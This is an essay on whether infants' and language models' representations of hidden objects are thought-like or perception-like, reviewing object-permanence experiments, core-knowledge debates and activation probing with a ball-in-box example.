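# Telling Thought-like from Perception-like Representations in Neural Networks

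## The hidden object and the hidden activation

A representation is a state of a mind or a machine that stands for something. Psychologists and philosophers sort representations into two broad kinds. A perception-like representation depends on present input and has the format of perception, like the one you have while looking at a red ball. A thought-like representation is one you can hold without the stimulus and use freely in inference with other representations, as when you work out an hour later, in another room, that the ball must have rolled under the sofa. The difference seems easy enough to tell in adults, who can report what they think. Infants cannot, and psychologists have argued for forty years over which kind of representation they have of an object that has gone out of sight. A similar question now arises for language models, because researchers can measure every internal state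 but still have to work out which kind of representation it is.

Much of the infant argument goes back to an experiment reported in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman, 1985). The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget had concluded that an object out of sight no longer exists for an infant under about nine months. Infants that young do not lift a cloth to get a toy hidden under it, even though they can lift and grasp. But searching requires doing two actions in the right order, and perhaps young infants cannot do that, so the 1985 experiment used a test that did not require them to use their hands.

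The infant sits on a parent's lap in front of a small black stage. A wooden screen lies flat on the floor of the stage, then swings up and over through 180 degrees until it lies flat on the far side, then swings back, like a drawbridge. The infant watches this again and again until its looking time has dropped by half, which took a little over seven trials on average. Now the experimenters put a bright yellow box behind the screen, in its path. The screen rises and hides the box. In the possible event it stops at 120 degrees, where it touches the box, and comes back down. In the impossible event it keeps going through the full 180 degrees, as though nothing stood there, and when it returns the box is intact. (A one-way mirror and a second, boxless stage produced the trick.)

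The researchers measured only looking. Two observers, who could not see the stage, watched the infant through peepholes and pressed a button whenever the infant looked at the stage. A trial ended once the infant had looked away for two seconds, or after 120 seconds.

By this point the full swing is familiar and the short swing is new, so an infant who has lost track of the box should look longer at the short swing, while one who has kept track of it should look longer at the full swing. The 21 infants looked reliably longer at the full swing on all three pairs of test trials. To check whether infants simply prefer watching a larger swing, the researchers tested another 22 with the box beside the screen, out of its path. The overall preference disappeared, although infants who saw the full swing first did look longer at it on the first pair. Baillargeon later repeated the main result with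 infants of four and a half months, and with those three-and-a-half-month-olds who habituated quickly.

### What longer looking measures

Psychologists call this method violation of expectation. They show the infant one event that fits an expectation the infant is thought to have and one that breaks it, then compare the responses. The method grew out of habituation, which tests whether infants can tell a new stimulus from a familiar one, but Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*, stress that the two have since become distinct. In one experiment they describe, infants of four and a half months, given no warm-up trials, looked longer when a hand let go of a box in mid-air and the box stayed there than when the hand let go of it on a platform. The difference disappeared when the hand kept hold of the box.

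Longer looking alone is weak evidence of a violated expectation, as Margoni and his co-authors acknowledge, because the unexpected event may also be more eye-catching. The method therefore depends heavily on its controls. A good control, such as the box beside the screen, keeps the eye-catching feature but removes the violation.

Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) examined the method as a whole in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, pooling 76 studies with 1,899 infants between 3 and 12 months old. The pool does not include the drawbridge study. For each study, they computed how much longer infants looked at the unexpected event than at the expected one, and how much longer they looked at the expected event, which was visually new, than at the last warm-up trial. The two effects were about the same size, 0.29 and 0.24 of a standard deviation,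 but the infants' age predicted the first and habituation predicted the second. One check for publication bias suggested that the published record inflates the first effect, but another found no sign of this. On balance, the results count against the idea that responses to the unexpected are just responses to visual novelty, at least across the literature. Individual results remain in dispute. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, attributed looking at the rotating screen to novelty and familiarity preferences, and Paulus (2022) would drop the method altogether.

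Even if the infants did register the box behind the screen, it isn't clear whether they were thinking about it. Baillargeon and colleagues concluded that five-month-olds understand that the box continues to exist and that one solid thing cannot pass through another, which would mean the infants were thinking about an object they couldn't see.

The alternative is that perception of the box continues for a while after the screen hides it. Perception routinely goes beyond the light that reaches the eye. A cat behind a picket fence, for example, looks like one cat. Kellman and Spelke (1983), in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, habituated four-month-olds to an object whose middle was hidden behind something nearer, then showed them either a complete object or two pieces with a gap. If the visible ends had moved together, the infants' looking suggested that they had perceived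 one connected object. A visual system that fills in a hidden middle might also keep representing a box for a few seconds after a screen covers it, and register a conflict when the screen sweeps through it. Both explanations predict the same looking times. But Kellman and Spelke's infants could always see the ends of the object, whereas the box was completely hidden, so the perceptual explanation requires more filling-in than their experiment tested.

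### The same question inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next piece of text. For example, a model might be given this story: "Ana puts the ball in the box and shuts the lid. She makes some tea. Then she wants to play, so to get the ball she opens the". A competent model gives most of the probability to "box". Some part of the computation has linked the end of the story to what happened to the ball at the start.

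The model first splits the story into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each a set of arithmetic operations that training has tuned. An activation is the vector the network computes at one layer for one input position, so the token "lid" has one activation at every layer. Each layer adds its result to the vector it receives, and engineers call the running total at each position the residual stream. Attention moves information between positions by computing how much weight to give each earlier position and mixing in its information accordingly. The activation at the final "the" can therefore carry information about a ball and a box.

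One can picture an activation with several thousand numbers as a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. A direction in that space is a particular way of moving through it, and researchers often find that some property of the text corresponds to how far the point lies along some direction. To look for one, they train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from activations. For Ana's ball, a researcher would write a large set of stories, half of them ending with the ball in the box, and collect the activation *h* at the last token of each. She would then fit a vector of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

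σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

comes out near 1 for the stories with the ball in the box and near 0 for the rest. Here *w* · *h* measures how far the activation lies along the direction *w*, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe also works on stories she held back, the ball's location is recoverable from the activation. She can then try an intervention, a change to the activation during the run. She might subtract some multiple of *w* from *h* and see whether the model still favours "box".

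If the probe works and outputs "the ball is in the box" for Ana's story, the researcher faces roughly the same question as Baillargeon and her colleagues. The activation may represent a fact about the story that later computation can use for any purpose. Or it may be a trace of the words "ball", "in" and "box" appearing close together, which the network carries forward much as vision might carry the box behind the screen. A natural counterpart to the 1985 control is the sentence "Ana puts the ball beside the box", which keeps the nouns but changes the fact. If the probe still outputs "in the box", it was responding to the nouns. Even a probe that passes this test shows only that the information is present, not whether the model uses it.

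The comparison is inexact in two ways. First, the psychologist gets one external measurement per trial, while the network researcher can read and overwrite any activation. This is the main reason to hope that a question left open by infant studies might be tractable in a machine. Second, the screen hides the box, but a language model can attend to the words of the story until the end, so it takes some work to say when its stimulus is gone.

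### Four marks of thought

If looking times and probes are not enough on their own to tell thought-like from perception-like representations, we need an account of what thought has that perception lacks. Four candidates come up repeatedly.

A representation persists if it remains usable after the input that caused it is gone. The box had been out of sight for about three seconds by the time the screen reached it, so whatever drove the infants' looking lasted at least that long. But a representation can persist without representing that its object persists, and Meltzoff and Moore (1998), in *Object Representation, Identity, and the Paradox of Early Permanence*, used this distinction to offer a rival account of the drawbridge experiment. On their view, the infant retains a representation of the box at its place. When the screen lies flat on the far side, the place is visible and the box is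 missing, and the mismatch holds the infant's attention. The infant need not have any belief about where the box was in the meantime. Likewise, in Ana's story, an activation could carry "ball in box" through the whole tea-making without anything in the network representing that the ball stayed there.

A representation is amodal if it does not depend on the sense or input format through which its content arrived. Infants of three to five months treat two adjacent objects as one if they see them move rigidly together. Streri and colleagues (1993), in *Modality specific and amodal aspects of object perception*, pointed out that if this depends on mechanisms specific to vision, infants might divide the world into objects differently when they explore it by touch. The matching question for a model is whether the same internal state occurs when Ana's story is given in French, or as a photograph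 if the model also takes images.

The vehicle of a content is the state that carries it. An explicit representation is a content with its own separable vehicle, which later processes can use directly. An implicit encoding is a content that can be recovered from a state or process but has no separate vehicle there. The drawbridge infants may well have had both. They could have represented the box's location explicitly, while the principle that solids do not pass through each other was only built into their visual system. Such a system might never continue one surface through another, yet contain no state that means "solids exclude each other". In the model, the ball's location would be explicit if one could change it in the activation without changing anything else, and later layers then used the new location.

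A representation is available for combination if it can join with many others, in different roles, to form new contents. Anyone who can think that the ball is in the box can also think that it isn't, or that the box is in the cupboard and so the ball is too. The infant evidence is patchy. Margoni and colleagues report that by three and a half months infants look longer when a tall object vanishes behind a screen too short to hide it. Infants don't respond to the same mismatch until about seven and a half months with containers, twelve months with covers and fourteen months with tubes. Their early representation of height seems tied to one kind of event. Margoni and colleagues' own explanation is that young infants don't yet include an object's height when they represent it going into a container, in which case there was no height representation to combine. Either way, success with the short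 screen doesn't let us predict success with the container.

### Content and format

The four marks concern what a system can do with a representation. A representation also has a content, which is what it represents, and a format, which is how it represents it. A drawing of the ball in the box and the sentence "The ball is in the box" both have the content that the ball is inside the box, but their formats differ. The drawing has an iconic format, in which relations among the parts mirror relations in the scene, so the ball-shaped patch is inside the box-shaped outline. The drawing also has to give the ball a particular position and size, which the sentence can leave out. The sentence has a propositional format, in which rules join discrete symbols, and adding "not" is enough to negate it. You can't make the drawing mean that the ball is *not* in the box without adding a symbol, such as a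 cross through it.

So content and format can each change while the other stays fixed. "This patch is red" and "This debt is unpaid", for example, share a format but have very different contents. Content that seems too sophisticated for perception, such as the continued existence of a hidden box, therefore does not by itself show that the format is that of a sentence. An iconic format does not obviously rule out concepts either. Mandler, in *On the Spatial Foundations of the Conceptual System and Its Enrichment*, proposes that infants' first concepts come from a mechanism that redescribes spatial information in iconic form.

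Looking times and probes both provide better evidence about a representation's content than about its format. The drawbridge result suggests that something in the infant carried information about the box, but it provides almost no evidence about how. Content and format are easier to confuse with a probe, because the researcher labels its output with a sentence, such as "the ball is in the box". The activation itself is a list of numbers, and other methods are needed to find out whether it has separate parts for ball, box and "in", something like a spatial layout, or neither.

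Two questions remain. The first is whether the marks separate thought from perception. If perception can outlast its stimulus by some seconds, or draw on touch as well as sight, then persistence and amodality are weaker evidence of thought than they seem. It is also unclear how to classify a representation that has two of the marks but lacks the other two. The second question is whether analysis of activations can show that a language model has representations with these marks. For each mark, this requires a measurement or intervention whose result depends on whether the model represents where Ana's ball is or has only a trace of the words about it.

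## The view that hidden-object knowledge is already thought

If perception can't represent objects at all, then an infant who keeps track of a hidden box must be thinking about it. Spelke argued for roughly this view in a 1988 chapter on where perceiving ends and thinking begins. She held that perception gives us surfaces and that we need thought to divide them into objects. On her view, we learn that an object is a single, bounded thing that persists in much the way we learn what it is made of or what it would sell for. *Core Physical Knowledge and the Marks of Thought* describes this as crediting infants with an intuitive theory of physics.

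She argued against two older views. Empiricists held that children build objects out of disorganised sensations, by learning the effects of their actions or by learning words. Gestalt psychologists held that perceivers have an unlearned tendency to organise experience into the simplest and most regular units, so even infants should see most objects as wholes.

Kellman and Spelke's experiments with partly hidden objects, such as a rod, challenged the gestalt view, because infants didn't perceive the visible ends of a stationary object as connected, however well the ends lined up. *Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2024) describes a follow-up in which the infants sat in a moving chair. When the rod moved with the chair, its image stayed in the middle of the infant's visual field, yet infants still perceived one connected rod. When the rod stood still while the chair moved, its image shifted,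 but infants didn't perceive a connected rod. Their perception depended on the rod's motion through the room, so the process that joins the ends must start from surfaces that vision has already located in three dimensions.

That is a good reason to distinguish representing objects from perceiving surfaces, but it doesn't show that representing objects is thinking. Spelke now says she drew that conclusion because thought was the only alternative she could conceive of.

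### Conceptual content in an iconic format

Susan Carey's argument doesn't depend on such a narrow view of perception. It concerns core knowledge, the early systems, shared with other animals, that infants use to represent things such as objects, number, places and agents. In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009) she accepts that these systems resemble perception in many ways. Each has a built-in mechanism that picks out one kind of entity, much as one part of vision computes depth from the differences between the two eyes' images. They work throughout life, and their format is probably iconic. But in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (2011) she still calls their representations conceptual, because of what they represent and what infants can do with them.

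Carey argues that the content of concepts like "object", "agent" and "goal" can't be defined in terms of shapes, colours, locations and paths. A baby might learn that when a bounded patch disappears edge-first behind another patch, a similar one usually appears on the far side. This regularity is useful, but it is only about patches and doesn't imply that anything continues to exist while out of sight. Carey knows of no way for a creature without language to learn the concept of an object from regularities like this.

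Her other argument is that infants use these representations, holding them in working memory, doing simple computations with them and acting on the result. One of her examples is a choice between containers of crackers, which *Tracking individuals via object-files* (Feigenson and Carey, 2003) describes in more detail. Infants of 10 and 12 months watched an experimenter put crackers into two opaque containers, then went to one of them. They chose the larger number when the choice was between one and two crackers or between two and three, but not between two and four or between three and six. They also preferred one large cracker to two small ones that together had half its area. So they seem to have added up the amount of food in each container from memory and compared the totals. Carey adds that the systems draw on one another. For example, infants interpret a collision differently depending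 on whether they take what collides to be agents or inert objects.

Carey's best evidence for an iconic format comes from number. Six-month-olds can tell 8 dots from 16 and 16 from 32, but not 8 from 12 or 16 from 24. Their success depends on the ratio, as it does when people compare lengths or brightnesses, which suggests that a larger quantity in the brain stands for a larger number. She is more tentative about objects. A memory of two boxes might consist of two small images, or of two symbols with a size attached to each. She favours images, partly because infants could then replay an event like a film, which might explain how they can notice that an event was impossible only after it has ended.

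This position depends on distinguishing content from format. Carey had given up the view by 2024, when she classified core knowledge as perceptual because of its format.

### Searching for the missing ball

The infants in the cracker experiment chose by total area, so their choices don't show that they could compare numbers of hidden things. To test whether infants can make that comparison, Feigenson and Carey used a method from *Bases for Object Individuation in Infancy*, in which Van de Walle, Carey and Prevor had tested 10- to 12-month-olds. The infant reaches into a box she can't see into, and the researchers measure how long she keeps searching.

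Feigenson and Carey's first experiment tested 32 infants, averaging 14 months and 22 days old. An experimenter placed ping-pong balls on top of a black box, pointed to them, and pushed them in through a slit in a cloth-covered opening. On two-ball trials, the experimenter secretly took one ball out through the back. After the infant retrieved the other ball and dropped it down a toy chute, the researchers measured how long the infant searched the box over the next ten seconds. If infants remember how many balls went in, they should keep searching after retrieving one of two balls but stop after retrieving the only one.

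Infants succeeded with one, two and three balls but failed with four. After seeing four balls go in and getting two out, they didn't reliably search longer than when only two had gone in, so they didn't seem to register even that four was more than two. A second experiment varied the size of the objects and showed that infants' searching depended on the number of objects, not their total volume.

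Feigenson and Carey explain this with object-files, temporary records that attention opens for individual objects and keeps linked to them as they move. Adults can maintain about three at once. An infant with three files can match them one by one against the balls she gets back, without a symbol for "three". On this account, she represents each hidden ball explicitly but their number only implicitly.

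This is good evidence of persistence, since the record of the missing ball survives while the infant fetches another one and plays with it. The infant also uses the record, both to make a comparison and to decide whether to keep searching. But the infants saw every ball go in, so the experiment doesn't test amodality, and one kind of comparison is only weak evidence of availability for combination. These infants were also roughly three times as old as those in the drawbridge experiment. The limit of three also applies when adults track moving things by eye, so someone who thinks object-files belong to vision can cite the same result.

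### Remembering a doll but not which doll

Kibbe and Leslie (2019), in *Conceptually Rich, Perceptually Sparse Object Representations*, found signs that six-month-olds remember a hidden object's category better than its appearance. If the infants' representation of the object were just a lingering percept, we would expect it to keep the appearance at least as well as the category.

When six-month-olds watch two objects go behind two screens, one after the other, they usually remember the features of only the second. They look longer if the first has vanished, but don't notice if it has changed shape. Kibbe and Leslie built on this finding, using a striped ball and a doll's head. For half of the 24 infants in their first experiment, the screen over the first-hidden object lifted to reveal the other object. These infants looked longer than those who saw the original object (p = .03), although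 the evidence was weak according to a Bayesian analysis.

The infants might have been responding to a change in colour or shape, so another 24 saw the same objects with the doll's head upside down. Inverting the head leaves its features in place but disrupts face processing. The swap now made no reliable difference. Kibbe and Leslie then compared the two kinds of swap in 30 new infants, who looked for about 11 seconds when the doll was upright and 6 when it was inverted. This time the statistical evidence was strong. In a final experiment, 24 infants gave no sign of noticing when the hidden object was swapped for a very different-looking one of the same category, such as a striped ball for a green one with red spots.

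So the infants seem to have remembered that the hidden thing was a doll but not what the doll looked like. Kibbe and Leslie suggest two explanations. Any representation of an object may automatically include a few basic categories, such as agent. Or the category may have to be bound to the object, as colour does, but last longer because it draws on long-term memory instead of fading sensory traces.

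Either way, the results support persistence, and they make it harder to explain persistence as an image that hasn't faded yet. But the stimuli were all visual and the infants didn't have to infer anything, so amodality and availability for combination remain untested. It is also unclear whether the surviving content is a concept. Kibbe and Leslie call content conceptual if it is a stored category that the mind applies from the top down. But turning a doll upside down would also disrupt a purely visual face detector, and if memory kept only that detector's output, the looking times could be the same. The final experiment also provides weaker evidence than the others, because it rests mainly on infants failing to show a difference, and the comparison between its swap and the ball-for-doll swap only just reached significance (p = .05).

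### Brain activity when an object disappears

Looking times are indirect evidence of what happens while an object is out of sight. Recordings of electrical activity from the scalp can be more direct. Kaufman and colleagues had found that gamma-band activity, a fast rhythm, increases over the temporal lobes of six-month-olds when an object moves out of sight behind something, and increases less if the object disintegrates first. Kampis, Parise and colleagues (2015), in *Neural signatures for sustaining object representations attributed to others*, measured this signal in eight-month-olds and also tested whether it occurs when only another person loses sight of the object.

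Fifteen infants watched videos of a woman looking at an object in a box with two open sides. The box turned, blocking first the woman's view and then the infant's. In the comparison videos, the object disintegrated before the box turned, so the same movement hid only empty space. When the box blocked the infant's view, brain activity between 25 and 35 cycles per second was higher if the box held an object than if it was empty (0.09 versus −0.07 microvolts, relative to baseline). Activity was also higher with an object inside when the box blocked only the woman's view, but this difference was reliable only in the left hemisphere.

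In a second study, with 15 other infants, the box again blocked the woman's view, but then the object disintegrated in full view of the infant. The woman should have falsely believed that it was still there. Gamma activity was higher than in a comparison video where she saw it disintegrate. Kampis and colleagues conclude that infants maintain a representation of the object for the woman even after they drop their own.

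The result for the infant's own view supports persistence, but only over about a second. If Kampis and colleagues are right about the woman's view, there is also some evidence of combination, since the infant can either take the same content ("there's an object in the box") to be true or attribute it to someone else. Amodality is untested, and so is the use of the representation to guide action, because the infants didn't have to act.

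I'd be more cautious about the woman's view than about the infant's.

Earlier work had established the signal for objects that were out of the infant's sight, but in this study the infant could still see the object when the box hid it from the woman. The infants also watched something disintegrate in the false-belief video, while at the same moment in the comparison video they saw a still, empty box. Kampis and colleagues reply that disintegration alone hadn't raised gamma activity in the earlier experiments, but those experiments used younger infants and different displays.

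### Mandler's accessible concepts

Mandler also believes that infants think, but she relies on different evidence. She proposes that the same mechanism redescribes spatial information in simpler form, whatever the subject matter. It might reduce many different movements to "thing goes into thing", for example. On her theory, infants have conscious access to the results. Nelson, in *A welcome turn to meaning in infant development* (2004), stresses Mandler's claim that forming concepts requires consciousness but sorting things by appearance doesn't. Mandler therefore treats habituation of looking as a test of perception, and looks for concepts in how infants handle and imitate things.

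In one of Mandler's tasks, an experimenter gives a toy dog a drink, then offers the infant a toy bird and a toy aeroplane. Infants tend to give the drink to the bird, even when it looks more like the aeroplane than like the dog. When offered another dog and a cat, they are as likely to choose the cat as the dog. Mandler infers that they understood the original event as an animal getting a drink. She also uses the distinction between perceptual and conceptual systems to explain why three-month-olds can distinguish cats from dogs in looking tasks, but infants handling toys don't separate the two until about the end of the first year. In the handling tasks, infants separate animals from vehicles by seven months.

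Shutts and Spelke (2004), in *Straddling the Perception–Conception Boundary*, agree that infants have explicit concepts by the end of the first year. They find the demands of learning a language the most persuasive evidence. A cup on a saucer, a ring on a finger and a fly on a ceiling don't look alike, so a child who learns "on" needs a more abstract idea of how one thing supports another. But they think infants have many systems, for objects, number, people and so on, rather than just one perceptual and one conceptual system, and that some of these have features of both.

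They also don't think that a method can reliably pick out one kind of knowledge. How long infants look at an object coming out from behind a screen can depend on something that happened more than a minute earlier, which is a long time for perception. Conversely, the infant who gives the bird a drink may simply have seen "thing with eyes and varied texture getting a drink". To rule this out, they suggest testing objects whose appearance gives no clue to their category. In an earlier experiment, 12-month-olds followed the "gaze" of a faceless object only if it had previously responded to a person. If infants also used such a history to choose which object to give a drink to, Mandler's explanation would be much stronger, though it would take further evidence to show that the concept was conscious.

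### Spelke's middle position

By the time of *What Babies Know* (2022), Spelke had given up the claim that infants represent objects with the same central system that adults use for explicit reasoning. Research on adults by Brian Scholl and others changed her mind. It found that adults share the infants' system and use it unconsciously, under limits of attention and working memory that don't apply to conscious reasoning. For example, adults can reason about twenty balls in a box but can't track twenty moving balls at once.

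Spelke still holds that this system is distinct from the perception of surfaces and forms. One reason is an experiment by Xu and Carey, in which 10-month-olds saw a toy duck and a shoe come out in turn from opposite sides of a single screen. When the screen was removed, the infants showed no sign of expecting two objects, though they had registered the difference between the duck and the shoe. In another experiment, with two screens and a visible gap between them, infants did expect two objects. They were tracking continuous paths and ignoring what the things looked like. She also still holds that the system represents abstract properties, such as the solidity of something nobody has touched, and that infants use these to infer and act.

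She now places core knowledge between perception and belief. To explain how it might work, she draws on Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum's proposal that infants have something like the physics engine in a video game. Such an engine stores each object's size, rough shape, mass, position and motion, and computes where everything will be a moment later. A hidden box would stay in the simulation, so the rotating screen should hit it. Vision would be more like a graphics engine, which computes how a scene looks from a given viewpoint.

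Spelke (2024), in *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know*, argues that format can't separate core knowledge from perception or thought, because all three may combine image-like simulations with language-like computations. She points out instead that core knowledge keeps the same limits from infancy to adulthood, is entirely unconscious, and probably depends on subcortical parts of the brain. But these features distinguish core knowledge from thought as much as from perception.

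Transfer between senses, or amodality, is not enough for thought either. Newborns who hear a series of syllables look longer at a display with a matching number of objects, if the numbers being compared are far enough apart, such as 4 and 12. This suggests that their sense of number spans hearing and vision. But one-month-olds who have only felt a rigid or a flexible nipple in their mouths also react differently to seeing rigid and flexible objects move, and Spelke discusses that result as part of the perception of surfaces.

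Much of Spelke's evidence on whether young children combine representations from separate systems is negative. Infants can represent a few individual objects or an approximate number, but not both at once, so they can't yet represent three shoes as three of a kind. Disoriented 18-month-olds in a rectangular room use the distances and directions of the walls to search for a hidden toy. They ignore a brightly coloured wall that they could use to pick the right corner, though they use such landmarks when they know which way they are facing. Spelke thinks language may later help children combine what the separate systems represent.

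Her best argument against calling core knowledge perception is that it keeps representing things that can't be seen. Animals find their way to places out of sight by remembering paths they took earlier, and people keep track of social relationships, which are never visible. Both abilities involve the hippocampus, a brain region associated with memory and planning. The argument is strong for places and people but weaker for objects, because it doesn't show that keeping track of a box hidden for three seconds requires anything more than vision.

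## The view that it is sophisticated perception

Adult vision can keep track of something out of sight for longer than three seconds. Scholl (2024), in *Perceptual (roots of) core knowledge*, cites experiments in which adults' object-files survived interruptions of at least eight seconds. In the usual test for an object-file, a letter appears briefly on one of several moving shapes. Adults later recognise the letter faster if it reappears on the same shape than on a different one, although they don't need to know which shape carried it. If a visual record can last that long, keeping track of the box behind the screen is not in itself evidence of thinking about it. The infants who searched for a missing ball are harder to explain this way, because they fetched another ball first. But eight seconds is only a minimum, and Scholl allows that object-files may last much longer.

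### What adults see

Since the late 1990s, Scholl, Alan Leslie and others have proposed that at least some core knowledge belongs to mid-level vision, the stage of visual processing that groups edges and patches into surfaces and objects and keeps attention on them as they move. On this view, the event looks wrong to infants when the screen sweeps through the place where the box was, so they don't need a theory of solid objects to be surprised by it.

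The main evidence is that the same conditions help or hinder tracking in both infants and adults. Infants have trouble tracking things that don't hold together, such as non-solid substances. This led Scholl and his colleagues to test adults, who also track such things poorly. Adults' object-files are impaired even when a single object splits in two. The researchers then tested infants again and found that breaking one cracker in two destroyed the infants' ability to track the quantity.

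Another parallel is that adults' visual memory, like infants' expectations, depends on the kind of event. Infants noticed when a tall object vanished behind a short screen months before they noticed the same mismatch with a container, which seemed to suggest that they can't freely combine what they represent. When adults watch objects go into containers, they are better at detecting changes that affect whether the object will fit, but they don't have this advantage when the object goes behind something. Adults can think about an object's width in either situation, so the restriction seems to come from vision, and the infants' uneven performance may have the same source.

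There are parallels for agents too. Infants treat certain movements, such as pursuit, as signs of an agent with a goal, and they expect agents to take direct routes. Adults can't help seeing one moving shape as chasing another, but only if the pursuer moves rationally.

Scholl also disputes Spelke's claim that perception represents visible surfaces while core knowledge represents the bodies they belong to. For example, adult vision seems to work out the shape of an object under a cloth, which requires going beyond the visible surface.

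The match is imperfect, however, as Scholl acknowledges. Infants seem to have preferences about whether one shape helps or hinders another in climbing a slope, but nobody has yet shown that vision itself registers helping. The way people refer to objects can affect how infants track them, whereas mid-level vision is largely unaffected by language. Conversely, adult vision seems to register how an object came to have its shape, which isn't part of most accounts of core knowledge. Further research might remove some of these mismatches. But the proposal is hard to test until someone can predict where infants and adults should match, because its defenders can count each match as support and attribute each mismatch to gaps in the research.

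In *Core Perception*, Bai, Hafri and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that much of core knowledge is perceptual in both infants and adults. They start with knowledge about objects, for example that objects persist, hold together, are solid and cause one another to move. They argue that adult vision represents all of this through processing that has the signatures of perception. It is fast and automatic, is triggered by specific sensory inputs, and interacts with other perceptual processes. It is also encapsulated, meaning that it isn't affected by what the person knows or believes, just as a visual illusion persists after you learn that it is one. They think the same is true of core knowledge of geometry, number and social life.

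These signatures were found in adults, so the argument works only if infants use the same system. Spelke agrees that they do. But we can't infer what happens to a representation next from the fact that a fast, automatic process produced it. The infants who compared two containers of crackers may have got their representations from vision and then used them in a way that vision doesn't.

### Carey's argument from format

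Carey used a different argument to conclude that core knowledge is perceptual. In 2024 she reexamined the properties that she and Spelke had used to distinguish core knowledge from perception, and argued that perception has them too.

Much of perception takes perceptual representations as its input, just as core knowledge often does. For example, the brain processes faces through a series of areas, each of which works on the output of earlier ones.

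Spelke had also described perception as specific to one sense. But reaching for something requires a representation of the space around you, which the brain computes by combining sight, hearing and the felt position of the body. Carey considers this representation a clear case of amodal perception.

People also seem to perceive some abstract properties, such as causation. When one disc runs into another and the second moves off, adults see the first as making the second move. This impression shows adaptation, meaning that long exposure to such collisions biases people against seeing later ones as causal. The bias occurs only for stimuli that fall on the same part of the retina as the earlier collisions, which would be strange if the collisions had changed what people think about causes. Carey says that perceived number and happy facial expressions show similar effects.

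Some researchers conclude that perception and thought don't differ in kind, in which case core knowledge can't lie between them. Carey holds that they do differ in kind, and that the difference is in their format. Perception has only iconic formats, while thought can be either iconic or propositional.

She argues that perception, like a drawing, has no symbols for "not", "all" or "same". If core knowledge is exclusively iconic, she concludes, it is a form of perception. She makes an exception for the innate capacity to learn language, which she counts as another core system, but one with a propositional format.

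The argument assumes that core knowledge has an iconic format, which Carey describes as a speculation and on which Spelke takes no position. But if Carey is right, persistence and amodality are of little use for finding thought in infants, and we should look instead for explicit symbols for concepts like "same" that can combine with "not" and "all".

### Four syllables but not five

Carey's main evidence that infants lack such symbols comes from Hochmann's *Representations of Abstract Relations in Infancy* (2022). Infants do register sameness in some way, since by three months they can get used to seeing pairs of identical things even when the things change from pair to pair. Hochmann wanted to know what format they represent it in.

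He proposes that infants represent two identical things as (X X). X is a variable that can stand for anything in a certain domain, such as syllables or shapes, but has only one value at a time. The schema can represent two ducks and then, a moment later, two cups, so infants can apply it to pairs they have never seen. It has a symbol for each thing but none for the relation between them, whereas adults can use a separate symbol, S, to form S(X, Y), meaning "X is the same as Y". (X X) therefore represents the two things explicitly but their sameness only implicitly, by repeating X. A neural network that responds alike to all repeated words could also be representing sameness only implicitly.

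The schema also has a fixed number of places. Three identical syllables require (X X X) and four require (X X X X). If infants can hold only about four items in working memory, they should fail with five syllables. They should also fail to represent "all the same", which applies to any number of things.

Hochmann tested these predictions in six experiments with 192 infants, mostly between 10 and 12 months old. On each trial the infant watched the same cartoon clip and heard a string of synthetic syllables. For half of the infants, 75% of the strings repeated one syllable ("ba ba ba ba") and 25% contained an odd one ("lo lo lo me"). Pupils widen in response to unexpected events, so if these infants had come to expect identical syllables, their pupils should have widened after the odd one. But a change of syllable might be surprising in itself, so the other infants heard identical and odd strings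 equally often as a control. The table shows how many millimetres wider the pupils were after odd strings than after identical strings of the same length.

| Identical strings | Odd strings | When odd strings were rare | When they were common | Reliable difference between groups? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four syllables | AAAB | 0.040 | −0.030 | Yes |
| Five syllables | AAAAB | 0.025 | 0.012 | No |
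| Six syllables | AAAAAB | 0.033 | 0.032 | No |
| Six syllables | AAABAA | 0.062 | 0.001 | Yes |
| Three to five syllables | AAAB | −0.003 | −0.010 | No |
| Two to four syllables | AAB | 0.0002 | 0.013 | No |

When the strings had four syllables, infants' pupils widened after an odd string only if odd strings were rare. With six syllables, they widened by the same amount whether or not odd strings were rare, which suggests that infants were responding only to the change of syllable. But when the odd syllable was the fourth of six instead of the last, rarity mattered again. Infants seem to have had an expectation about the fourth syllable but not the sixth, even though a longer string gives more evidence that the syllables are the same.

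In the last two experiments, the infants who mostly heard strings of identical syllables heard them in varying lengths. Identical strings of any one length were now no more common than the odd strings, so an odd string should have surprised only an infant who had noticed that the syllables were usually *all* the same. The infants showed no sign of surprise, even when no string had more than four syllables. Hochmann acknowledges that the changes in length may have distracted them.

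The evidence that infants succeed with four syllables is better than the evidence that they fail with more. When odd strings were rare, pupils widened by fairly similar amounts for four, five and six syllables. The difference between four syllables and more comes largely from the comparison groups, especially from the infants whose pupils were unexpectedly wider after four identical syllables than after an odd string. Hochmann suggests that these infants found the repetition interesting. A test of whether the effect of rarity depended on length was just significant (p = .047), but a Bayesian version favoured no such dependence. Hochmann also compared each infant with the average of the relevant comparison group and found a larger effect for four syllables than for five or six, but this method ignores the uncertainty in those averages, each of which came from only 16 infants.

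### Matching one pair to another

The results for older children fit the schema better. In relational matching, a child who sees two triangles must match them with two squares rather than a square and a cross. This is easy with a symbol for "same", because both pairs yield the same symbol, S. With (X X), the child would need X to stand for a triangle and a square at once, but a variable can have only one value at a time. The schema therefore predicts that infants can recognise one identical pair after another, but can't match two pairs to each other. Children generally fail at relational matching until they are four or five, although infants can match a single triangle to another triangle.

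Children who know the word "same" tend to succeed at relational matching. Many two-year-olds say the word, but according to Carey almost none have mastered its relational meaning, compared with fewer than half of three-year-olds and 80% of four-year-olds. Chimpanzees that failed at relational matching have also succeeded after learning a symbol for "same". As Hochmann notes, though, the word might just make the relation more salient to a child who could already represent it, so these results don't establish that children acquire the concept by learning the word.

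Carey finds a similar change in how people match large arrays of pictures. Animals and young children can learn to match one array of identical pictures with another, but they rely on how varied the pictures are, which is a matter of degree. Humans over four use a rule such as "match all the same with all the same, and not all the same with not all the same".

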